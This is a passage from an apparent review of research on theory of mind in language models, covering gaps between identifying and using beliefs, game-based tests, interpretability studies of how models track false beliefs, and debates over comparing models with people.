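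However, with the reminder, the model no longer has to realise that Mary's knowledge matters or work out what she knows. It only has to predict what she will do. A pupil who can solve an equation on the blackboard but can't get from a word problem to the equation may be failing to use what they know about algebra, or may lack an ability that word problems require. The model's improvement is consistent with either kind of explanation.

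Saxena and colleagues also gave the models an example question with its correct answer. This raised Llama's score on behaviour questions to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example was always a behaviour question, and the correct answer to those is always what an unaware person would do. Llama may therefore have learned to choose that kind of answer without making more use of what the characters knew. If it had used that information more, its judgment score should have risen too.

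The remaining errors also don't show that a capacity is missing, because another kind of help might remove them. Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help with three larger models. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| Reminder of its answer about awareness | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
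| "Think step by step" | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Think step by step about who is aware of what | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and thinking about awareness | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

With more help than the reminder, Llama-3.1-405B was right nine times out of ten, so its poor results with the reminder alone did not show that it was incapable of judging Mary fairly. But the last two rows are not good evidence that the models already had the ability, because these instructions tell them exactly what to consider.

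Saxena and colleagues accept that their results do not settle the question. They tested only three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

### Gaps in the opposite direction

Saxena and colleagues found a model that did better on applied questions than on explicit ones, which should not happen if using a belief always requires identifying it first. They used DynToM, a test in which two characters' beliefs, feelings and intentions change over five scenes. The explicit questions are about one scene, for example what Henry, a hotel analyst, believes at the start, when he notices suspicious activity in the lobby. The applied questions are about how mental states are related or how they change over the story.

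| Model | Explicit | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 16.6% | 11.7% |

Qwen scored higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones, and Llama showed the reverse. But Qwen outscored Llama on both types, so this is not a double dissociation by Shallice's standard. "Applied" also means something different here, because describing how Henry's belief changes does not involve predicting or judging what he does. None of these scores is high, given that guessing would score about 14%, and Qwen may have done better on the applied questions only because it could rule out their wrong answers more easily.

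The researchers also gave the models a table of the correct mental states in every scene. Qwen's overall score on DynToM rose from 35.7% to only 42.2%, and Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%. The models had trouble reasoning about the characters' beliefs and feelings even when they did not have to infer them.

*Jev-ToM* (2026) reports a larger reversal for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On BigToM, a set of stories about whether a character witnesses an event, the model got 65.0% of the belief questions right and 92.0% of the questions that required applying a mental state. On a wider set of questions from several tests, the two scores were almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.7%.

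This is encouraging but does not show that newer models have closed the gap in *SimpleToM*. GPT-3.5, which is several years older, got 68.2% and 93.0% on the same BigToM questions. Since the older model does as well as a new one, the scores probably depend more on the questions than on how well the models understand people. One can also predict behaviour correctly without considering beliefs, as when one animal expects another to go where the food is.

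### Two equivalent worlds

A person who understands how beliefs and desires lead to action should be able to apply this understanding in unfamiliar surroundings and to infer from someone's actions what that person probably thought or wanted. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on both abilities in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

GPT-4o was given a description of a room in which a character called Jason stands next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside them, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he may like both fruits or only one. The model had to predict which container he would open.

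The nine possible combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of likes and dislikes make 243 cases. The researchers tested GPT-4o on all of them, using the probability it gave to each answer, and compared its predictions with those of a simple set of rules meant to represent human reasoning. Under these rules, Jason opens the nearby box unless he thinks that it contains only a fruit he dislikes and that the basket contains one he likes. GPT-4o's predictions matched these rules more closely than they matched simpler ones that left out his beliefs, his desires or the distance.

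The second world was a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the character can't see both. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. Every case in the room has a counterpart here, with the earlier film replacing the box and the later one replacing the basket.

GPT-4o's predictions matched the rules less closely this time, and the correlation between its predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.56). The correlation should have been close to 1 if GPT-4o had been applying the same principles to both.

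The two worlds have similar logic, but walking 50 steps is a small inconvenience and waiting an extra 85 minutes is a large one. A sensible person might expect Jason to cross the room for an apple but not to wait that long for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues agree that the change from effort to time probably explains why GPT-4o matched the rules less well. The rules also predict the box in 85% of cases, so much of the correlation may depend on the few cases in which Jason should cross the room. The researchers did not give the questions to people, so we don't know how well people's predictions would correlate with the rules.

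GPT-4o also had to infer Jason's beliefs, his desires or both from his actions. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly similar in the two worlds, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.18 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs and desires together.

The last test used only one world at a time, so differences between walking and waiting do not affect it. It also does not assume that GPT-4o should reason like a person, only that its answers should agree with one another. By Bayes' rule,

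P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

Suppose Jason dislikes oranges, and GPT-4o gives a 90% chance that he will cross the room if he thinks the box contains oranges and a 10% chance if he thinks it contains apples. Jason then crosses the room. If the two beliefs were equally likely to begin with, GPT-4o should assign a 90% probability to his having thought the box contained oranges. If GPT-4o infers that he probably thought the box contained apples, its explanation conflicts with its own predictions.

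GPT-4o's inferences fell well short of this kind of agreement with its predictions. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more forgiving test, which checked whether GPT-4o would predict Jason's action from the belief or desire it had inferred, and it often did not.

The paper concludes that the predictions and inferences are unrelated, but this result doesn't justify so strong a claim because they partly agreed. The mismatch is still good evidence that GPT-4o was not using one consistent account of how Jason's mind works. The paper covers only a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

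### Acting on a prediction

*SimpleToM* tests models on predicting what somebody else will do, but a model may also need to decide what to do itself. *Position* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own choices to them. A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will always choose rock, but does not choose paper, has literal but not functional theory of mind. These terms do not match the earlier pair, because predicting that Mary will pay is applied theory of mind for Gu and colleagues but would count as literal in *Position*.

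The inspection game described earlier tests functional theory of mind. Sohail and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 earned far less than people until the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. It worked in only about 5% of rounds without this instruction and 47% with it, compared with 34% for people.

GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, matched people without any such instruction. It also played a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer programs that reasoned at three different depths. People earned slightly less as the programs became more sophisticated, whereas GPT-5 earned more.

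Sohail and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how deeply each player thought the opponent was reasoning. The best strategy is to reason one step further than the opponent. GPT-5 adapted to do this against all three programs. People did so against the simplest program and to some extent against the next, but not against the most sophisticated. GPT-5 had an advantage because it could see a list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. The analysis left out the 45% of trials in which the statistical model did not clearly favour one depth.

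Even so, the result suggests that GPT-5 can use what it works out about others in at least some settings. It adapted to an opponent that was predicting its moves, yet it got more than a third of the behaviour questions in *SimpleToM* wrong. Perhaps it is more obvious in a game than in a story about mouldy chips that the other person's thinking matters.

In more complicated settings, models have done much worse at acting than at answering questions. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven models on tasks in a simulated environment, most of which require three agents to coordinate. It reports that on the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 answered 52.5% of the questions correctly and completed 5.0% of the tasks. None of the seven models completed any hard task reliably.

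These tasks also require planning and communication, so a model could fail them even if it used its beliefs about the other agents correctly. Researchers could test whether using beliefs was the difficulty by comparing these tasks with equally long ones in which every agent has the same information.

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) has the same problem. It tested 11 small models that process both pictures and text. One simulated character knew which of two boxes contained a reward, and had to guide another character to it or away from it using speech, movement, gaze and facial expressions. Telling the models to consider the other character's beliefs did not reliably change their behavior. But most of the models could not produce coherent movements or gaze, so their behavior could not show whether they could use those beliefs.

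### Whether people show the same gap

Gu and colleagues collected one human answer to each of the three questions for 50 of their stories. People did well on all three, and their scores dropped much less than the models' did from the mental-state question to the other two.

The sample is small enough that if people got 90% right on one kind of question, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The researchers also kept only stories for which three people agreed on what an unaware person would do, so it is not surprising that other people gave the expected answers about behaviour. But they did not select stories for agreement about judgment, so people's consistency on those questions is more informative.

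People do show a gap in other situations. Ian Apperly distinguishes between inferring what somebody thinks, storing that information, and using it. In the director task, participants can easily see which compartments are closed at the back, so inferring what the director can't see should not be hard. Yet the adults in Navarro's study often failed to ignore an object hidden from the director, and Gu and colleagues cite Apperly's account of frequent errors. People seem to struggle mostly with using the information, especially when an object that only they can see fits the director's request better.

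Saxena and colleagues also cite Apperly for evidence that people with certain clinical conditions can identify others' beliefs correctly but fail to use them to predict behaviour. This kind of gap therefore occurs in people too, but language models are unusual in showing it in two-sentence stories that people find easy.

Adults often let their own knowledge influence their predictions about somebody who lacks it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5, however, did not show this bias in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026), which used a false-belief task that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom had used in 2007 to demonstrate the bias in people. GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100% to the answer that followed from the character's belief.

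But when GPT-5 predicts that Mary will report mould she does not know about, its mistake looks very much like the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 avoids that bias in a task where people show it, but makes a similar mistake in stories where people mostly don't. This may be because a story about a moved object is immediately recognisable as a false-belief test, unlike one about a can of Pringles.

Apperly's distinction also helps to explain what the reminders do. A language model can reread the whole story, but it can reread its inference about Mary only if it has written it down. A reminder puts that inference in the text, so any remaining errors should mainly be errors in using it. With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.9% of the behaviour questions right, which suggests that it could use the information that Mary was ignorant once it was in the text. Llama-3.1-405B still got only 25.8% of the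 judgments right with a reminder, so it had real difficulty using that information.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, also told GPT-4o mini the characters' relevant beliefs. In one scenario, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", and the listener knows that the handle is broken. In some versions, the researchers also told the model whether the speaker knew this, because that affects whether the speaker is making a request or asking if the window can be opened. The model still often chose actions for the listener that did not fit the two characters' beliefs. However, GPT-4o mini is a small model, and choosing the right action also depends on understanding indirect requests.

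Claude's improvement suggests another explanation for the gap in *SimpleToM*. Asking whether Mary is aware of the mould prompts the model to infer what she knows, but asking what she will do next does not. Claude may therefore not have inferred that she was unaware until it was asked about her awareness, in which case it did not fail to use a belief it had already identified. Its answers alone cannot show whether it had made that inference when it predicted her behaviour.

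## What happens inside a language model when it answers a false-belief question

A language model that passes both the Sally story and the false-photograph task may use the same mechanism for both, one that detects when something is out of date, or it may have a separate mechanism for beliefs. Its scores could be the same either way. But if anyone can download the model, researchers can also record every number it computes and change any of them while it runs.

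A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Each layer contains dozens of attention heads, small units that copy information from one position in the text to another. The model produces its answer from the list at the last token of the prompt, so any information it uses from the story has to reach that position.

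### Swapping one part between two runs

Causal mediation measures how much a single part of the model contributes to an answer. It needs two prompts that match except in one respect, and it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the output of one attention head at the last token.
2. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace that head's output with the recorded one.
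3. Measure how far the answer moves in the direction we would expect if the head carries whatever differs between the prompts.

The measurement uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each head,

score = (logit of expected answer − logit of original answer) after the swap − the same difference before the swap.

If the expected answer trails the other answer by 8 logits before the swap and by 3 afterwards, the head scores 5. Each logit multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7, so this is a large effect for one head. Repeating the procedure for every head shows which ones affect the answer.

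### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, made such maps for three kinds of task. In each, something either keeps its old content when the world changes or ends up matching the new state of the world:

| Task | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away, then Bob moves his food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck, then drives away | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
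| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture, then Bob moves the truck | Bob moves the truck, then the photographer takes a picture | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python code | b is a copy of list a, then an item in a changes | b is another name for list a, then an item in a changes | What is that item in b? |

In Python, a copy of a list keeps its old contents when the original list changes, just as a photograph still shows a truck where it was before it moved. If a variable is only a second name for the same list, its contents change too. Code that copies a list and then changes the original therefore has the same structure as the false-belief story, without any people, pictures or events.

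To find heads that carry the mismatch, the researchers used two stories that differed in whether Alice was out of date but had the same right answer. In one story the truck goes from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice knowing, and in the other it goes from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She would look on Elm Avenue in both. If a head carries the information that Alice is up to date, copying its output from the second story into the first should change the answer to Juniper Lane. That answer is wrong for both stories, so copying a head that only carried the right answer would not have this effect. To find heads that carry the answer, the researchers kept Alice's situation the same and changed the answer.

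They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and 1,920 attention heads. The heads that mattered most for the mismatch were in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the mismatch and answer scores correlated at only 0.26. When both the mismatch and the answer differed between the prompts, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its effect almost perfectly (r = 0.98). So the model seems to work in two stages, first detecting whether Alice's belief is out of date and then retrieving a location.

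The next table shows how closely the maps for different tasks agree:

| Tasks compared | Mismatch | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and Python code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and Python code | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The correlation between the false-belief task and the code task is the most informative, because the two share almost no wording. If the model had only memorised the usual plot of a false-belief story, we would not expect answering a question about a Python list to depend on the same attention heads.

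These correlations can be high even if some heads matter only for beliefs, because most of the 1,920 heads have little effect and a few dozen with large scores largely determine the result. Counting the heads with statistically significant effects gives no consistent sign of an extra set for beliefs. For the mismatch, 49 heads had a significant effect in the belief task and 19 in the photograph task, so at least 30 reached significance only for beliefs. But the threshold was higher for photographs, and in a second model, Gemma-2-27B, more heads reached significance for photographs (47) than for beliefs (38).

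### Moving beliefs with a signal from code

The same heads could still carry different information in different tasks. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 heads that were important for the mismatch in the belief task and calculated how each head's average output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They then pushed each head's output in the direction of that difference while the model answered questions from the same task or another one, and compared the effect with that of a push of the same size in a random direction.

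A direction from the belief task moved belief answers towards the wrong location by 20.9 logits. A direction from photographs moved them by 23.2 logits, and one from Python code by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

| Questions about | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
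| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The top row is strong evidence that these heads do not have a special signal for false beliefs, because a signal that normally indicates a separate copy of a list can change the model's answer about where Alice will look. The other rows show that the signals are not fully interchangeable, since the code direction had less than a quarter of the usual effect on questions about photographs.

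The heads might instead only indicate "choose the first place", because the out-of-date answer is always the first place mentioned in the stories. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used 144 Python programs, where they could vary the answer's position independently. On these programs, the mismatch heads' outputs fell into groups according to whether b was a copy, and followed the answer's position much less closely.

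Sahin and colleagues made the swaps only at the last token, which is the main limitation. By then the model may already have computed that Alice did not see the truck move, which requires using the link between seeing an event and knowing about it. The Python task does not require this. The model could therefore have parts that specialise in tracking what people know and pass their results to general machinery that also handles photographs and code. Sahin and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such parts.

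The evidence also comes from few models and simple stories. The researchers repeated the belief and photograph comparisons on Gemma-2-27B with similar results, but they tested code and steering only on Qwen. The stories used three settings, each with one character's belief and one change. Models may need other mechanisms when characters come and go and tell one another things. In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on deliberately difficult stories of this kind.

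### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a model retrieves the answer. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-70B and stories about two people in a restaurant. In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in the cup.

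While reading the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup with the label for the second drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token. Attention then looks back to where the model stored the same labels and retrieves the label "second drink". In another lookback, the model uses this label to find the word "coffee".

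The best evidence for the intermediate label comes from a swap between two stories. The right answer was "coffee", the second drink, in one story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. The researchers copied the whole list of numbers at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the list already encoded the word itself. But when they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. Since "beer" was not the right answer to either prompt, the list must have encoded something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

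A third lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model attaches a label to that sentence. At the question, it uses a copy of the label to retrieve information about Carla, so that Bob's beliefs can include what she did. Replacing the sentence's numbers with those from a story in which Bob could see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the numbers at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to replace both, which makes sense if the model was matching two copies of one label.

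Nobody in these stories is mistaken. Each person fills one container and either knows what is in the other or doesn't, so the stories test knowledge and ignorance more than false belief. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, and they found it in two other models, including the Qwen model that Sahin and colleagues used.

The two accounts fit together fairly well. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch signal determines whether the model needs the old location or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. They tested part of this by changing the signal just before layer 42 and recording where 26 answer-fetching heads attended. The change shifted the heads' attention from the old location to the current one in false-belief stories, and the other way in true-belief stories.

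The model's answers changed much less than the heads' attention. The model switched to the other location in 31% of true-belief stories and only 5% of false-belief stories, so something besides these heads must help determine the answer. With only two locations, it is also hard to distinguish a signal that indicates which location to look up from a bias towards one of them, and stories with three or more locations would help.

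The lookback for what characters can see is also the most plausible place to find a part that deals only with minds. It operates earlier in the text than the last token, where the mismatch study made its swaps. But a model might use the same lookback for any sentence that connects two things, such as one stating that changes to one list also affect another, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

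### Keeping belief apart from reality

When a model reads that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, it has to keep track of both colours and give the right one when asked. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, searched for small sets of directions in the model's lists of numbers that control how it does this. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

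They found two sets of directions that control the model's answer. One set, at the colour word, stores the colour. Directions trained to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about reality, roughly 90% as strongly, so this storage does not seem to be specific to beliefs. The other set, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes or the real one. The directions that select belief were at most 28% as effective at selecting reality, and vice versa.

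This double dissociation in a language model resembles Chater's allergy example, because the two kinds of question rely on the same store but each also needs a small component of its own.

The study also shows that finding information in a model does not establish that the model uses it. From the model's internal numbers at a colour word, a simple classifier could always tell whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, even though the directions that store the colour there do not select between belief and reality. Earlier work relied more on such classifiers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used them to identify both a character's belief and the reader's own view from the attention heads of two small models. In that study, altering what the classifiers had found also changed the models' answers, which is better evidence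 that the models used it.

In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same team tested whether beliefs have their own selector. They compared beliefs with paintings, the past and hypothetical situations, all of which can give a cup a different colour from its real one. Directions trained on one context also worked on the others, averaging between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models on a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control. Belief was not an exception to this pattern, though paintings may have been.

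This agrees with the evidence from photographs and code, but the models had only about 3 billion parameters and the prompts stated what each character believed. In the team's other paper, models of this size could not reliably infer a belief from what someone had seen. The result therefore concerns retrieving a belief stated in the text, which is the easier part of the Sally story.

The companion paper may also help explain why some models identify a belief but do not use it. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. One set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who it said would get the object. Another always changed who would get the object but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model. So a model can use different internal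 signals to report a fact and to draw a conclusion from it. Something similar might explain why a model correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould and then predicts that she will report it. But these prompts were about colours, and nobody has shown that this causes the errors in *SimpleToM*.

### Removing whole groups of units

Other researchers have borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find a theory-of-mind region in the brain. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. They found the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the false-belief stories compared with the false-photograph stories, set them to zero, and tested the models again.

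Removing these units did not lower scores on three theory-of-mind tests significantly more than removing random units did. Removing units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic lowered all three scores more. The method worked no better for mathematics, where removing the least responsive units did the most harm. It is therefore more likely that 20 stories were too few, or that a unit's response is a poor guide to what it contributes, than that the models have no units for beliefs.

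Tsvilodub and colleagues had more success using many more stories, modelled on several kinds of brain-imaging experiment. In 20 models, removing the units they found lowered scores on theory of mind and pragmatics somewhat more than removing unresponsive units did. The effect came mainly from units found with false-belief stories and economic games. Removing these units lowered scores similarly on a task that only requires keeping track of objects, which again suggests that they track changes in a situation whether or not anyone has a belief about them.

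The main evidence for specialisation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (including Python), physical reasoning and social reasoning. When two tasks came from the same area, an average of 12.9% of the neurons identified for either task were identified for both, compared with 3.0% when the tasks came from different areas.

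The finding that social reasoning and code use largely different neurons is compatible with the finding that beliefs and code depend on the same attention heads. These neurons transform information at one position in the text, while attention heads move it between positions. A model could have specialised neurons for working out what people feel or want, and general heads that supply the information those neurons use.

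The tasks also differ. In Han and colleagues' belief task, Ali sees a candle either inside or outside a bakery, and the model has to say whether he believes or doubts that it is in the bakery. The model does not have to set aside the facts in favour of a false belief, and the task had no version with a photograph. Most of the other social tasks were about emotions, relationships or right and wrong.

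The evidence is also weakest for social reasoning. Disrupting the neurons identified for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percentage points and on non-social tasks by 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The neurons identified for different social tasks overlapped by only 8.6%. These models therefore do not seem to use one common set of neurons for all social tasks, although such short lists would leave out neurons that contribute weakly to many tasks.

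### Comparison with the human brain

In people, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and researchers have not found a comparable group of attention heads in Qwen. But the mismatch heads may not have the same function as that brain region. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues, which found that activity in the region reflected what someone thought, regardless of whether it was true. The mismatch heads instead reflect whether a belief is out of date, but not which location it is about.

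A swap is more like brain damage than a brain scan, because it shows how much a part contributes to the answer. The patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction generally had trouble with both false beliefs and false photographs. Qwen is similar in that a push to the same heads can change its answers to questions about both.

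## Whether a split in an animal or a machine says anything about the human mind

Comparing Qwen with brain-damaged patients raises a problem that applies to every animal and machine described so far. Neuropsychologists study patients to learn about healthy people. Someone might hope to learn about people in the same way from a chimpanzee that tracks knowledge but not false belief, or from a language model that identifies a belief but does not use it. Written out in full, the argument would be:

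1. The system passes task A and fails task B, while people pass both.
2. The failure is not due to the task demands of B.
3. The system passes A by the means people use.
4. So those means can exist without whatever else B needs.
5. So the human faculty has separable parts.

Statement 4 follows from the first three, at least for the system in question. Statement 5 is about people, and to reach it we need an assumption that is not on the list.

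### Whether people pass both tests

Some splits disappear on closer inspection. LLaMA2 did well on the faux pas test because it was biased towards the answers that happened to be correct, and infants' success on gaze measures often fails to replicate. Less obviously, people may not do as well as we suppose. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have recently recognised this danger, but Buckner thinks AI researchers have given it very little attention.

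People's scores on false-belief tests can depend on which participants the researchers count. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the same false-belief and true-belief stories to GPT-3 and to 1,156 people online. GPT-3 got 74.5% right and people got 82.7%. But the human figure leaves out 513 participants who had made a mistake when asked where the object was at the start and end of the story. When the researchers included them and counted everyone who named one of the two possible places, people were right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3.

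The researchers had planned the exclusions in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the simple questions named neither place, which suggests that those participants were not paying attention. So the higher figure is probably the better estimate of what people can do. Without the attention check, GPT-3 would have appeared to match people on this task.

### What a failure shows

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example from infancy. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In puppet shows, where they only have to watch, babies look longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface.

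In other cases the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. A chimpanzee doesn't have the vocal tract for English, so its failure to speak English tells us little about whether it could learn a language. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack some ability that language requires. Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair".

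Of the false-belief studies, those with rhesus monkeys come closest to this standard. The monkeys did not have to answer a question or resist food, and they failed even when the person's belief matched their own.

It is harder to make a fair comparison with a language model, because a demand that people hardly notice may be a serious obstacle for the model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle:

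- The question may require an extra skill. Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers simply check which sentence the model finds more probable.
- The model may not have enough room to work. A student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it at once with pen and paper, and a model may likewise need to write out intermediate steps.
- Another process may interfere. A small network trained on a type of addition had already learned a general method, but memorised answers continued to get in its way.

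All three may have affected the results described earlier. Some models failed Ullman's altered stories because they missed physical facts. Claude did better on many altered stories when it could write out its reasoning. GPT-4o's tendency to correct users may have interfered with its answers about what they believed.

Unequal instructions can also create a false gap. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

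Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues for taking failures more seriously. If a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, we shouldn't average the results and conclude that it is 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised the easy answers. That suspicion is reasonable, but many people who understand multiplication would also get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper, so we need to know whether the machine had anything equivalent.

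Researchers risk excusing every failure in this way. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recommends that they state what each task requires besides theory of mind and include a control that tests whether the model can do it. If a model understands transparent bags in a story without characters but still gets Sam's belief wrong, trouble with transparency is no longer a good explanation for the error.

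### Kosinski's dilemma

Passing a theory-of-mind test can be as misleading as failing one. The first version of Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* offered two explanations for GPT-3.5's success with false-belief stories. Either the model had something like theory of mind, or it had found unknown patterns in language that let it pass without it. In the second case, Kosinski argued, psychologists would have to reconsider decades of research, because if AI can pass without theory of mind, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?"

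The model would seem to be relevant to people whether or not it has theory of mind. If it does, a split in its abilities is a split in the kind of ability people have. If it doesn't, the tests psychologists give to people don't measure theory of mind.

Trott and colleagues name the two responses. On the "duck test" view, something that behaves as if it tracks beliefs probably does. Researchers have credited infants and apes with tracking beliefs because they passed false-belief tasks, so it seems inconsistent not to do the same for a machine that passes. On the opposing view, "axiomatic rejection", a language model cannot attribute beliefs because it lacks, for example, a body or a social life. If it passes, the test must be flawed, and no further test of its behaviour could settle the matter.

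Ullman rejects the dilemma, because a test can be valid for people without being valid for machines. We don't judge minds by behaviour alone. It would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but we can ignore the same words from a recording triggered by a sensor. We also know that a child has had far less input than a language model, and we have reason to think the two are built differently.

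Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test. Researchers put a red mark on the forehead of a child or an animal, show it its reflection, and conclude that it recognises itself if it touches its own forehead. In the illustration, an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. When the robot passes, the engineer claims that either it recognises itself or the mirror test is not valid for people. Neither has to be true, because children don't pass by following the robot's rule.

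The robot shows that the dilemma is false, but not that language models resemble the robot. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reports that one version of GPT-3 solved 60% of the revised tasks when they included only false beliefs and 20% when they also included true-belief controls. That model probably relied partly on a crude rule, such as assuming that the character is wrong. GPT-4 still did well with the controls, so such a rule can't explain most of its success.

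Models could still be using more complex shortcuts. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, point out that people with theory of mind wrote the text and gave the feedback used to train models. A model might therefore learn to reproduce the results of people's reasoning without reasoning in the same way. They suggest testing models on tasks with a radically different structure from published ones, since changing only the names and objects is not enough.

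### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from running two questions together. Suppose that a person sees an action and attributes a mental state, and that a model does the same:

person: mental state = *f*(action)

model: mental state′ = *f*′(action)

We can ask whether the two mental states are the same, which is a question about matching behaviour, or whether *f*′ is the same as *f*, which is about matching computation. A table of answers to every multiplication problem anyone is likely to ask would match the behaviour of someone who can multiply, but not the computation.

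A model can pass a false-belief test without tracking what the character believes. For example, if Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away, a model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens.

A high score on task A supports statement 1 of the argument, which is about behaviour, but is weak evidence for statement 3, which is about computation. Vision researchers have had a similar dispute. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), many of them saw that artificial neural networks were about as accurate as people at recognising objects, and supposed that the networks did it in the same way. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in 2023 that the evidence for this was remarkably weak.

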